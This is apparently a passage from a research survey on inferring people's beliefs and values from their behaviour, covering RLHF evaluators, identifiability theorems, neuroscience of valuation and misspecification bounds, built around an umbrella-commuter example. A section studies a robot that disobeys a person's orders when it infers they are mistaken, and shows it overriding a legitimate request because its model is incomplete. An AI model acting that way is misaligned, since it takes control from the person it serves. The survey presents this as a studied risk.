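The true belief gives the best result in three of the four columns. The robot with a probability of 0.1 does better when the evaluator thinks it is perfect. Misjudging a perfect robot worsens the result far more here than overrating a clumsy one. Assuming the robot is perfect worsens the result by only 0.37 when its true probability is 0.3, and by 1.09 when it is 0.5.

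To test whether such beliefs affect real people, the researchers asked participants to compare 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. One video in each pair showed faster driving and the other more cautious driving, all of it legal. Beforehand, one group watched the car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group watched nothing. Of 259 participants, 146 passed the checks on attention and data quality, and the analysis used 46 from each group.

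People who had seen the crash chose cautious driving more often than people who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect size, Cliff's delta, was 0.31, which the researchers call small. A delta of 0.31 means that if we pick one person at random from each group, the one who saw the crash is 31 percentage points more likely to be the more cautious of the two than the less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group. The analysis included only answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

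The crash video might have changed people's values instead of their beliefs, by making safety feel more important. The researchers have some evidence against this. They asked people which skills the car still needed to learn, and had GPT-4 rate the answers for safety concerns. Answers from people who had seen the crash were rated lower, so the video probably changed what they thought of the car. But it could also have changed their values, and the comparisons alone cannot show how much of the effect came from each.

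Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing evaluators examples of the AI's current behaviour before they compare clips. They don't consider this manipulation as long as the examples are representative. Showing only the AI's successes would also change people's choices, but by giving them a false belief about how the AI behaves.

### Changing how people choose

All the methods so far try to fit the model to the evaluators. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, try the reverse and influence evaluators to choose as the model assumes. They taught people the rewards in a delivery game, in which a vehicle loses 1 for each move and gains 50 for reaching its destination, and asked them to compare routes. They then tried to shift people's choices towards partial return or towards regret in three ways:

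- **Showing the score.** Some people saw each clip's partial return or regret. Both scores moved choices in the intended direction ($p < 0.01$, with about 40 people in each group). This is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the rewards already.
- **Training.** Other people learned to calculate one of the scores. Both scores again had a clear effect ($p < 0.01$, with 10 people in each group). When people moved on to a new game, training in partial return still worked but training in regret did not, apparently because it had tired them out.
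- **Changing the question.** The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved choices towards partial return ($p < 0.05$, with 9 people in each group). Asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no significant effect on how well regret fitted them.

Choices that fit the model better usually led to better reward functions. But people trained in partial return followed it closely, and the program still learned worse rewards from them than from the control group. In a version of the game with random teleportation, a question designed to make people think about expected outcomes moved them significantly towards regret instead.

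One objection is that this changes the data to suit the method. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change how people express their reward function, not the function itself. That is nearly true by design in their experiments, because the researchers taught participants the rewards and could check their answers against them. It is less certain when people judge by their own values, which may partly form as they answer. The paper itself cites evidence that evaluators sometimes override their own judgement when they think their answers will train an AI.

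The objection is weaker when the question is clearer. If people are asked "Which do you prefer?", some will consider what happens after the clip and others won't. A question about immediate outcomes asks them to leave out their predictions, including any based on false beliefs. A commuter who answers it will judge the umbrella and the soaking shown in the clips, not the rain they expect. Training people to judge by regret has the opposite effect, because they have to work out the best action from their own beliefs about the world, and their answers will reflect any false beliefs more faithfully than before. The delivery game could not reveal this problem because the researchers had taught everyone how it worked.

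## Looking inside the brain or the program

Watching people, experimenting on them and asking them to compare clips all give evidence about what they do or say. Reading an agent's program, or tracing the activity in a person's brain, would also show how the behaviour comes about. This extra information might help get round Armstrong and Mindermann's theorems, which concern behaviour, but it is not always enough. Even the full program of Armstrong's two-button agent did not show what the agent wanted.

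### Three levels of access

Armstrong later distinguished three levels of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers only the agent's policy. White-box knowledge adds the parts of the program and how they connect, but not what any part means. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for those parts, such as "beliefs", "preferences" and "action selector".

Take the commuter who halves every forecast and loses 10 by getting wet. An observer with black-box access can try every forecast and will find that the commuter carries an umbrella when the forecast is above 20%. An observer with white-box access can read the program, but the names in it are meaningless:

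```
x = 0.5 * forecast
y = 10
if x * y > 1:  carry the umbrella
otherwise:     leave it at home
```

A second commuter's program contains only a lookup table. The table lists every whole-number forecast from 0% to 100%, with "leave" next to those from 0% to 20% and "carry" next to the rest.

| Access | Calculating commuter | Lookup commuter |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Carries above 20% | Carries above 20% |
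| White-box | Halves the forecast, multiplies by 10 and compares the result with 1 | Finds the forecast in the table and does what the row lists |
| Structured white-box | $x$ is a belief about rain, $y$ is the loss from getting wet, and the last two lines select the action | The whole program selects the action, and no part is a belief or a value |

White-box access can reveal differences that behaviour doesn't. A commuter who believed every forecast and lost only 5 by getting wet would also switch at 20%, so this commuter and the one who halves forecasts would make the same choice at every forecast. But their programs contain different numbers. When the forecast is 15%, going without an umbrella has an expected loss of 1.5 for the commuter who halves forecasts and 0.75 for the one who trusts them, so a helper should pack an umbrella only for the first.

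This depends on reading the program correctly. It multiplies 0.5, the forecast and 10, and someone could group the 0.5 with the 10 rather than with the forecast, which would describe a commuter who trusts the forecast and loses 5. The order of the steps supports grouping the 0.5 with the forecast, but a programmer might have chosen that order for convenience. The evidence would be stronger if the program also used $x$ elsewhere, for example to decide whether to water the garden.

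### Do the labels follow from the mechanism?

Armstrong thinks labels require their own assumptions, which he calls structural assumptions. An observer who assumes only that a belief and a preference both feed into an action selector could label $y$ the belief and $x$ the preference. Under those labels, the commuter has one fixed belief and a dislike of rain that rises and falls with the forecast. Armstrong suggests adding the assumption that preferences change much more slowly than beliefs. This rules out the swap, because $x$ changes from morning to morning and $y$ never does. It does not rule out the negated explanation, in which $y$ is how much the commuter enjoys getting wet and the last two lines pick the worse option.

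For people, Armstrong would add many more assumptions, for example that red faces and shouting indicate anger, or that sudden changes in preferences come with personal crises. In the optimistic case, a few of these assumptions would let an algorithm sort a brain into sensible parts. In the pessimistic case, beliefs, preferences and biases are so mixed together that even a long list of examples would not be enough to separate them.

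His post *Preferences and biases, the information argument* gives a reason why someone has to supply such assumptions. A person's preferences and biases together contain more information than the person's policy, so the extra information must come from somewhere else. An AI that already understood human concepts might need only a short instruction that refers to them. But this argument compares preferences and biases only with behaviour. A mechanism also contains more information than the behaviour it produces, as the two commuters who switch at 20% show, so the argument does not prove that the mechanism is insufficient to identify a person's preferences and biases.

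Some of Armstrong's readers thought that the mechanism itself favours certain labels. One gave the example of hockey, where teams change ends for the second period. If we describe a team as having a target and a set of skills, we only need to change the target to predict its play in the second period. Without this division, we would have to describe its play all over again. Armstrong replied that people find the division simple because they already have a theory of mind, and that it might not be simple for an AI without one. He agreed that the question was worth testing.

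The reader seems right that if changing one part redirects everything else, that part deserves its own label, whoever is looking. But the example doesn't show whether the team likes or hates scoring. A team that hated scoring and always picked the option it liked less would need the same single change at the start of the second period.

Another reader doubted that preferences have to be part of the program. If the program's parts are $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$, preferences might be some function $f(a,b,c,d)$ that only onlookers calculate. Suppose the commuter's program stores a loss of 3 for discomfort and a loss of 7 for catching cold, and compares $3x + 7x$ with 1. The total loss from getting wet is 10, but the number 10 appears nowhere in the program.

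Armstrong answered that such a function is just a labelled model in the onlookers' heads. That is true, but the onlookers have to choose the function, and different functions extract different preferences from the same parts. Given the lookup table, one function might divide 1 by the switching point and return a loss of 5. Another might assume that the commuter halves forecasts and return 10. The choice depends on what the onlookers want to do. As *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* points out, Dennett's intentional stance is for predicting an agent, whereas Armstrong wants to know people's preferences in order to satisfy them. Someone who only wanted to predict the lookup commuter could use the table without either function.

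### The simplest account of the mechanism

Armstrong and Mindermann's simplicity theorem does not rule out that the sensible pair is the shortest way to produce a person's behaviour. A critic of their paper pointed out that each degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair plus a little more, so a search that tried shorter programs first would find the sensible pair before the others. Armstrong agreed this was possible but doubted it.

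Both were discussing the shortest program that reproduces the behaviour, which may not be the program the agent runs. The rule "Carry the umbrella when the forecast is above 20%" is shorter than either commuter's program and contains no beliefs or values. An observer who knows the agent's real mechanism can instead look for the simplest account of that mechanism, and require every part of the account to match a part of it.

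This requirement excludes the greedy and anti-greedy explanations of the calculating commuter. Both describe a program that gives each action a reward for matching the policy and then compares the rewards, and the commuter's program has no such step. The negated explanation meets the requirement because it has the same parts under different names. The indifferent explanation, which treats the whole program as an action selector and leaves the reward empty, also meets it, and is the correct explanation of the lookup commuter. Armstrong notes that this kind of explanation is especially simple because it doesn't require specifying where one module ends and the next begins.

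Knowing the mechanism therefore rules out some absurd explanations without further assumptions about what people want. But an observer still has to assume that $y$ is a value and that the commuter is trying to avoid the loss.

A human brain can't be a lookup table, because a table covering every combination of 100 yes-or-no facts would need about $10^{30}$ rows, far more than a brain has connections. People must calculate instead, but the calculation may not have separate parts for beliefs and values. The critic expected better theories of the brain to describe many components, and expected people to disagree about which ones an AI should serve and which it should improve on.

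### Partly separate systems in the brain

Some brain areas seem to specialize in what things are worth. The best-known example is the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes. A review, *The orbitofrontal cortex*, describes neurons there that respond to the taste, smell or sight of a food when a macaque is hungry, but not after it has eaten its fill and no longer wants that food.

Murray, Moylan and colleagues (2015), in *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*, temporarily inactivated two parts of the orbitofrontal cortex in macaques. Monkeys normally avoid a food after eating a lot of it. Inactivating the rear part, area 13, disrupted this avoidance only when done during the meal, while inactivating the front part, area 11, disrupted it only when done during the later choice. Area 13 therefore seems to update the food's value, and area 11 seems to use that value to choose.

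Damage to different prefrontal areas also has different effects. Baxter, Gaffan and colleagues (2009) studied rhesus monkeys with damage to the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, which is further to the side than the orbital area, in *Ventrolateral prefrontal cortex is required for performance of a strategy implementation task*. These monkeys had trouble using a strategy to earn rewards efficiently, but still changed their choices when a reward lost its value. Monkeys with orbital damage showed the opposite pattern. The two results together are stronger evidence than a single deficit, because a difference in difficulty between the tasks can't explain both.

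The University of Pittsburgh Brain Institute's *Specializations for decision making in primate prefrontal cortex* describes a contrast even closer to that between values and beliefs. The orbitofrontal cortex updates valuations according to how desirable a reward is given the animal's current needs, while the ventrolateral prefrontal cortex updates them according to how available the reward is. If people's brains work the same way, leaving dry clothes at the commuter's office would mainly involve the first area, and a new forecast would mainly involve the second. But both areas update valuations, which are more like $pL$ than like $p$ or $L$ alone.

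The two areas send connections to a third, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex. Medical Xpress (2017) reports an experiment by Peter Rudebeck and colleagues on monkeys with damage there. The monkeys could choose by probability alone or by value alone, but they were worse at combining the two. A commuter with a similar problem might expect rain and hate getting wet, yet leave the umbrella at home. Someone who saw only this behaviour would probably conclude that the commuter didn't expect rain or didn't much mind getting wet.

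*Cortical areas needed for choosing actions based on desires* (Manohar and Akam, 2017) discusses a study of six patients with ventromedial damage. They had more difficulty adjusting their behaviour when a goal changed than healthy people or patients with temporal lobe damage. The sample is small, but the result fits the work on monkeys.

Brain areas correspond less neatly to beliefs and values in rats. Panayi and Killcross (2018), in *Functional heterogeneity within the rodent lateral orbitofrontal cortex*, found that damage to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex disrupted the effect of devaluing a food when a cue predicted the food, but not when the rat had to act to get it. Someone who labelled this area "value" after the first test would have wrongly expected the damage to disrupt the effect in the second.

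### Neurons and signals that combine the two

Recordings from single neurons show both separation and mixing. *Dynamic coding and sequential integration of multiple reward attributes* (Grabenhorst and Báez-Mendoza, 2025) reports recordings from two monkeys in the amygdala, a group of nuclei deep in the brain. On each trial, one picture showed the probability of a reward and the next showed its size. Of 483 neurons, 148 (about 30%) responded to probability, and 70 did so in the same direction for two quite different kinds of picture. The researchers kept only neurons that seemed to respond to the task, so the share in the whole amygdala is probably lower.

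Some of these neurons carried information about the reward's probability but not its size, like $p$ in the commuter's case. Many others responded first to probability and then to size. One neuron fired more when the probability was low and, a moment later, fired more when the reward was small. An observer who saw only the first response might label the neuron a belief about how likely the reward is, even though its activity also reflects the reward's size. Other neurons tracked the variance of the reward, which depends on both probability and size.

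These monkeys did not have to choose anything during the recordings, but *Value coding by primate amygdala neurons complies with the continuity axiom* adds data from a task with choices. Continuity is one of the conditions for expected utility. It requires that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. A neuron's activity satisfies this condition only if a higher probability can make up for a smaller reward. Such a neuron represents a combined value, from which nobody could recover the probability and the reward size separately.

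Learning can combine beliefs and values more thoroughly. In a common model, the brain stores a value $V$ for a situation and updates it after each reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

The difference $r - V$ is the reward prediction error, and $\alpha$ sets the speed of learning. Neuroscientists have long thought that the chemical dopamine signals this error. Suppose a commuter without an umbrella gets soaked one morning in five, and each soaking is a loss of 10. The value of leaving home without an umbrella settles at around $-2$, as it does for someone who loses 4 from a soaking but lives where it rains every other morning. $V$ stores neither the chance of rain nor the loss from getting wet.

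This explains how a habit can persist after it stops being useful. If a friend leaves dry clothes at the first commuter's office, a soaking becomes a loss of only 3, and the true value of going without an umbrella rises to $-0.6$. The stored value is still $-2$, so the commuter keeps carrying an umbrella and never has the experience that would correct $V$. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* found dopamine signals that resemble errors in predicting the values of actions, especially in a part of the striatum that researchers associate with habits.

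Some habits may not involve a stored value. According to *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, dopamine in the tail of a mouse's striatum signals how unexpected an action is, and strengthens the link between a sound and an action when the mouse repeats that action. This signal alone could not teach the mice to seek rewards, but together with reward prediction errors it made learned responses more stable. The resulting habit resembles a row in the lookup commuter's table, although the mouse first needed rewards to learn which response to repeat.

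Dopamine also helps blur the line between beliefs and values. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025) trained rats to expect one neutral cue to follow another before either was linked to reward. Dopamine release tracked errors in predicting these cues as well as errors in predicting rewards, so a scientist could not assume from a burst of dopamine that the rat had learned something about value.

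### Could wants be a kind of prediction?

According to one theory, active inference, brains represent preferences as predictions. *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference* (Millidge, Seth and colleagues, 2020) compares active inference with control as inference, a similar approach from machine learning.

In control as inference, the agent has an unbiased model of the world and a separate variable, $\mathcal{O}$, for whether a step was optimal. The reward sets the probability of this variable:

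$$P(\mathcal{O} \mid s, a) = e^{r(s,a)}$$

The commuter's estimate of the chance of rain and the loss from getting wet would then be in different places. In active inference, the agent's model is biased towards the observations it prefers. The agent still predicts what each plan would probably lead to, but it favours plans whose results match the biased model. If reward is the natural logarithm of the probability in that model, a loss of 10 from getting wet makes staying dry about 22,000 times as likely as getting wet. Someone who found this number in the commuter's brain might mistake it for extreme optimism about the weather, when it represents a strong dislike of getting wet.

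Millidge and colleagues say that active inference loses a degree of freedom by putting value into the model of the world. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) goes further, describing the theory as one in which the symmetry between beliefs and preferences is part of what makes something an agent. Researchers still dispute whether brains work like this. But if two programs can store preferences so differently and both choose well, an observer needs to know which design a brain uses before reading anything from it.

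### Byrnes and Millidge on where human values come from

The AI alignment researcher Steven Byrnes rejects the idea that wanting is a kind of predicting. In *Valence & Normativity*, he argues that someone lying in bed can predict the results of getting up and of staying in bed equally well. He says the choice depends on valence, a positive or negative number that one part of the brain assigns to each thought another part produces. A plan with positive valence stays in mind and usually leads to action, while the brain discards a plan with negative valence and tries another thought.

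The part that produces thoughts is a model of the world, which learns by predicting upcoming sensory input. Someone who opens an empty wallet comes to believe it is empty, however much they want the cash. Valence comes originally from innate drives, such as avoiding pain and eating when hungry. *Two subsystems*, from another series by Byrnes, assigns these drives mainly to the hypothalamus and brainstem and says that more than 90% of the brain, including the cortex, learns from scratch. Byrnes concludes that the distinction between facts and values has "a pretty clean correspondence" to the brain's large-scale anatomy and algorithms.

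If Byrnes is right, an observer could find the boundary between believing and wanting, but would still have to decide which wants are final values. Valence spreads from results to whatever leads to them, so a commuter who hates getting wet will come to like the thought of packing an umbrella. That valence includes a belief that the umbrella will help, much like the total value in De Font-Reaulx's formula. The innate drives are not goals either, because goals such as getting out of debt are made of learned concepts. Byrnes prefers to use "values" for what people say when asked about their values, and accepts that these may have little effect on what they do. A smoker who wants a cigarette and wishes not to want it has a drive, a valence and a stated value, and a brain scan that found all three would not show which one a helper should serve.

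*Valence & Beliefs* describes two ways that beliefs and values also affect each other in Byrnes's model. First, valence steers attention. An engineer looking for flaws in a new design has to keep thinking "and then it will fail", which is unpleasant, so the engineer tends to stop early and remain too confident. Second, the brain uses valence as evidence when it forms concepts. People tend to call a close-knit group a "cult" partly because they dislike it, and then treat the word as a plain description. Byrnes says most people don't deceive themselves about whether they have packed an umbrella, because they would soon get wet. The commuter is therefore an unusually easy case. Political beliefs are much harder to separate from values because they rarely have immediate bad consequences for the believer.

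Beren Millidge, the first author of the comparison with control as inference, has a different account, which he calls highly speculative. He thinks most human values are concepts people learn from language and culture. The cortex learns these concepts by prediction, roughly as a language model does, and places related ones close together. Other systems attach reward to some concepts, and the reward spreads to their neighbours. Innate rewards dominate when basic needs are pressing, but people who are safe and fed rely more on their culture's ideas of what they should do.

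This makes beliefs and values much harder to separate. If a commuter keeps hearing about umbrellas alongside things they find embarrassing, the two concepts move closer together and the umbrella becomes less appealing, even though the commuter has learned nothing about umbrellas or the weather. An experimenter who assumed that information changes only beliefs would misread the result. Millidge adds that no protected part of the brain holds a fixed utility function, and that habits of thought can persist after the values behind them have changed.

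The two accounts suggest looking for values in different places. Byrnes puts more weight on innate drives, and expects differences in their strength to lead people to different moral conclusions even after long reflection. Millidge would look at learned concepts in the cortex and the rewards attached to them. Both think people acquire their goals during their lives, so neither expects to find a finished list of values in the older parts of the brain.

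Millidge also applies his account to AI. He expects a model trained on human writing to form concepts of human values much like ours, because it learns from similar material. But he thinks having these concepts is separate from pursuing them, and that pursuing them depends on further training. Finding the concept of staying dry inside an AI would show that the AI could represent the commuter's wish, but we would need other evidence to show that it was trying to fulfil that wish.

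## Checking a proposed separation

Two splits of a commuter's beliefs and values can predict the commuter's next action equally well and still recommend opposite actions, so accurate prediction doesn't show that a split produced by one of these methods is correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a simple example in which the reward for each action is the logarithm of its probability. A commuter who carries an umbrella on 90% of mornings then gets $-0.11$ for carrying it and $-2.30$ for going without. Under noisy rationality, these rewards reproduce the commuter's choice probabilities exactly, but a helper who used them would only copy the commuter.

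A good fit to a person's behavior is not evidence for the assumed planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that for any policy that gives every action a positive probability, there is a reward that would lead a noisily rational agent to follow that policy. If the person decides in another way, a method that assumes noisy rationality still produces a definite reward, but it may not be the person's own.

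### A misread commuter

The pessimist believes that the chance of rain is $b = 0.5$, when it is really $q = 0.2$, and loses $L = 4$ by getting wet. An observer offers heavier and heavier umbrellas and finds that the pessimist carries any that costs less than 2. The observer assumes that the pessimist's beliefs are true, and so divides by the wrong probability:

$$\hat L = \frac{bL}{q} = \frac{0.5 \times 4}{0.2} = 10$$

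The inferred loss is 2.5 times too high, the same factor by which the pessimist overestimates rain. The split still predicts behavior correctly on every ordinary morning, whatever the umbrella weighs.

A helper who trusts this figure will pack an ordinary umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.1, although it is worth packing only above 0.25. When the chance is 0.2, the helper packs the umbrella just as the pessimist did, which wastes 0.2 a morning, so the help achieves nothing.

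The helper's mistake does more harm in unfamiliar choices. Suppose it is pouring, and a taxi costs the equivalent of 7. The helper orders one because it thinks walking in the rain would be a loss of 10 for the pessimist. The loss would really be only 4, so the pessimist pays 7 to avoid it. Without the helper, the pessimist would have walked, because a false belief about how often it rains makes no difference once it is raining.

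### Tests that could catch the error

| Test | Result if the split were right | Actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the method on a simulated pessimist with $L = 4$ | It returns 4 | It returns 10 |
| Tell the pessimist the real chance of rain | They still carry umbrellas costing up to 2 | They carry umbrellas costing up to 0.8 |
| Measure $L$ in another way, with the sprinkler | They pay up to 10 to avoid it | They pay up to 4 |
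| Repeat the inference with other assumed beliefs | $\hat L$ stays near 10 | $\hat L$ runs from 20 (if $b = 0.1$) to 4 (if $b = 0.5$) |

Simulated agents are useful because the researcher knows their actual beliefs and values. The test in the table works only because someone thought to simulate a commuter with false beliefs, since the method would have scored perfectly on one with true beliefs.

*Bias or Optimality?* (Godara, 2025) questions a well-known finding about how people learn. Psychologists had concluded that people learn more from good news and from news that confirms their choices, based on experiments where people repeatedly choose between two uncertain options. Godara simulated an agent with neither bias, which updated its beliefs by Bayes' rule, and fitted the usual learning model to its choices. The fitted model wrongly showed both biases. A Bayesian agent learns less from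 each new result as its evidence accumulates, so it switches options less often, and the usual model can represent this only as bias.

In the simulations of *Human irrationality*, assuming the wrong kind of irrationality harmed inferences about a person's values far more than the irrationality itself did. One simulated person sees only a few steps ahead and walks to a small reward because a larger one is out of sight. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the larger reward can't be much better.

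Simulations can reveal a faulty method, but a method that passes may still fail on people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) cites a review of preference-learning methods published between 2012 and 2024, which found that researchers had tested fewer than half of them on anyone but themselves. In the paper's own study, people often gave different ratings to clips with similar scores, while simulated raters did not. The people may have been careless or may have cared about something the score left out, but nobody could check, because their reward functions were unknown.

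The natural substitute is the person's own judgement after someone has corrected their beliefs. If the pessimist sees the forecaster's record and is then glad to leave the umbrella at home, that counts strongly against $L = 10$. But there is no agreed procedure for obtaining such judgements. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists as open questions whether people judge AI outputs better if they have more time or discuss their answers first. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, names limited counterfactual reasoning as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI. Asking people what they would want if they knew the facts requires this kind of reasoning, which is easy for a commuter with an umbrella but much harder for someone whose whole life depends on the belief in question.

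Agreement between methods is good evidence only if they don't share a false assumption. Bets on rain and payments for accurate forecasts will give the same answer about the pessimist's beliefs even if money is worth more to the pessimist on wet days, because both methods assume that it isn't. The sprinkler adds more evidence because it doesn't depend on beliefs about the weather. But all three methods assume that people usually choose the better option, so their agreement isn't evidence against the negated split, in which the commuter loves getting wet and always chooses badly.

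When varying the assumptions, an observer should pay more attention to the advice than to the numbers. At a 0.2 chance of rain, the helper packs the umbrella if $\hat L$ is above 5, which happens if the commuter's assumed probability of rain is below 0.4. So the observer only needs to know whether the commuter's belief is above or below 0.4.

### How much a wrong model distorts the values

No realistic model of human decisions will be completely accurate, as Skalse and Abate stress. It therefore matters whether a small misspecification, meaning a mismatch between the assumed model and how people really decide, leads to only a small error in the inferred values.

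Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that an observer can infer the wrong reward even with a model that predicts behaviour accurately. For any problem with a continuous range of actions, any assumed model and any record of behaviour, they can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts, and for whom the recorded actions are the most likely ones. The squared error in the reward the observer infers for this person is still more than half the largest possible.

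In their illustration, someone picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1 and gets a reward of $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, which is highest at $a = \theta$. An observer who sees a pick of 0.9 infers that $\theta$ is close to 1. But suppose people with $\theta$ almost 0 are a billion times as likely as the model predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.9. If the interval is narrow enough, they still hardly ever pick a number in it, so the model is almost perfect. Yet the best explanation of a pick inside the interval is now a $\theta$ near 0.

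Hong and colleagues consider such people unlikely, and give a condition that excludes them. Both the real and the assumed choice probabilities must be strongly log-concave. This means that the logarithm of each action's probability, as a function of the reward parameters $\theta$, curves downwards everywhere at a rate of at least $c$. Each action then points towards one region of values, with no second peak far away like the one the quirk creates. Under this condition,

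$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\big[D_{KL}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared error in the inferred reward. On the right, $D_{KL}$ measures how far the assumed choice probabilities $\tilde\pi$ are from the real ones $\pi^*$ when both use the true reward. A more accurate choice model therefore lowers the upper bound on the error.

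The limit can still be high. Suppose the pessimist is noisily rational with $\beta = 1$ and carries an ordinary umbrella on 73% of mornings. A model with true beliefs and the correct $L$ of 4 would predict 45%, a divergence of 0.16. If $L$ can be anything from 0 to 10, $c$ is about 0.0044, so the theorem's limit on the error in $L$ is about 8.6. The actual error is 6, so the observer gets the values badly wrong even though the pessimist meets the condition.

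Hong and colleagues also tested human behaviour by having ten people play Lunar Lander, with the landing pad's position as the unknown reward. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate them, then inferred the pad's position using a series of models ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation. The closer the model was to the imitation, the smaller the error, and no small mismatch in the model caused a large error in the inferred position. This is encouraging, but the test was an easy one because the reward was a single number and each model was a blend of near-perfect play and the imitation. A researcher who guesses at someone's biases may be wrong in ways that these blends don't cover.

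### Which errors are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters. Multiplying a reward function by 100 puts it far from the original without changing any decision. A tiny reward function and its negative are close together but lead to opposite actions. Their own measure compares how two reward functions rank policies, and runs from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for opposite rankings.

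By this measure, a mistake about the noise level $\beta$ is harmless, because it only multiplies all the inferred rewards by the same number. This stops being true if the observer has fixed one of the rewards in advance. Suppose the rain-hater has $\beta = 1$ and carries an umbrella on 73% of mornings. An observer who assumes $\beta = 2$ and fixes the reward for carrying an umbrella at $-1$ will infer $L = 7.5$ instead of 10.

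*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the positive result to people who are slightly mistaken about their objective. What an observer learns from them carries over to new environments about as well as their own behaviour does. This extension requires one nearby reward function to explain the person's behaviour in every environment. The pessimist does not meet this condition, because the umbrellas imply a loss of 10 and the taxi implies a loss of 4.

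Even tiny errors about how the world works, or about discounting, can still put the inferred reward off by at least 0.5 on Skalse and Abate's scale. Small errors in the observed choice probabilities can be just as damaging. If a commuter carries an umbrella on 50.1% of mornings and the observer records 49.9%, the inferred preference reverses. That mistake does little harm while nothing else changes, because the commuter is almost indifferent.

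These results seem to contradict Hong and colleagues, who also prove that, under their condition, slightly false beliefs about how the world works cause only limited errors. The results differ mostly because they cover different sets of reward functions. Suppose the observer assumes a 0.21 chance of rain instead of 0.20. If the only unknown is the loss from getting wet, $\hat L$ changes from 10 to 9.5. If the reward can be any function, the observer might have settled on an absurd one, such as the huge reward for going without an umbrella in rain, and then the same small change reverses the advice. For this reason, Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards, but they warn that the true reward must remain among them.

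### When the true values are not on the list

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that takes orders from a person who sometimes gives mistaken ones. The robot infers from the orders how much the person cares about each of several features, then does what it calculates is best, even if that means disobeying. If its model is correct, an ideal robot of this kind never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and it does better if the person makes mistakes.

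A robot whose model leaves out features the person cares about becomes overconfident and disobeys too often. In simulations, it could do worse than a robot that simply obeyed. Suppose a helper thinks only wetness and weight matter. The commuter has three umbrellas that keep off rain equally well and asks for the medium-weight one, because it belongs to a colleague who wants it back. The helper thinks the umbrellas differ only in weight, so it concludes that the best one must be the lightest or the heaviest. It therefore treats the request as a mistake and packs the lightest.

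Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot obeyed more than it needed to, but still did better than a purely obedient one. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

They also suggest a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys the first ten orders, say, and checks whether each one would be the best choice under some set of values. Almost every order will pass if the robot has enough features, so if many fail, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. This test would detect the missing colleague but not the misread pessimist, because $L = 10$ explains every umbrella the pessimist carries.

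### Acting when several splits survive

Suppose the tests leave a helper with two possibilities, a loss of 10 or a loss of 4, each with probability 0.5. The helper knows the real chance of rain.

The most cautious policy is to act only where the splits agree. Under both, the helper should pack an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.25 and leave it out when the chance is below 0.1. Between those values, the helper leaves the choice to the commuter, and so gives no help on the mornings when the pessimist's false belief does harm. Every additional split that can't be ruled out widens this range. If the negated split is one of them, the helper can never act, so even this policy needs an assumption about what people want.

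The helper could instead ask more questions, such as whether the commuter would pay 7 to avoid a certain soaking. At a 0.2 chance of rain, packing loses less on average (1 against 1.4), but it wastes 0.2 if the commuter is the pessimist. The expected waste is 0.1, so an answer is worth at most 0.1 for one morning and at most 10 over a hundred such mornings. Questions take up people's time, and an answer can mislead if the person misunderstands the question, so the choice of questions matters. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses this choice for rewards that the evidence leaves underspecified.

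Weighing the splits by their probabilities always gives an answer. Here the average loss from getting wet is 7, so the helper packs an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 0.14. But we cannot infer the probabilities from behaviour that the splits predict equally well, and extreme possibilities can dominate the average. If the helper gives a 1% chance to a loss of 1,000, the threshold falls to 0.06. Weighing is reasonable for minor decisions that someone can reverse, such as packing a bag. Asking, or waiting until the splits agree, is easier to justify when a decision is high-stakes or permanent.

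### Defining manipulation

A split can also help to define when someone has manipulated a person. Armstrong and Mindermann, who treat high regret as the sign that an AI has overridden a person's reward function $R$, want to tell an informative advertisement from a manipulative one in the same way. They calculate the regret of an AI's action $a$ as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(a, R) = \max_b V_R^{\pi \mid b} - V_R^{\pi \mid a}$$

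Here $V_R^{\pi \mid a}$ is the total reward, according to $R$, that the person gets by following their own policy after the AI does $a$, and $b$ ranges over everything else the AI could have done.

The definition is reliable only if $R$ is correct. Suppose an AI can tell the pessimist the true chance of rain, 0.2, or say nothing. If it tells them, they leave the umbrella at home. With the correct loss of 4, this reduces their expected loss from 1 to 0.8, so the AI has helped. With the misread loss of 10, their expected loss rises from 1 to 2, so the honest forecast counts as manipulation, and an umbrella seller who maintained the pessimist's false belief would count as helping them.

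Degenerate splits make the definition useless. For example, the greedy split rewards the commuter for doing whatever they do, so they would have no regret even after brain surgery.
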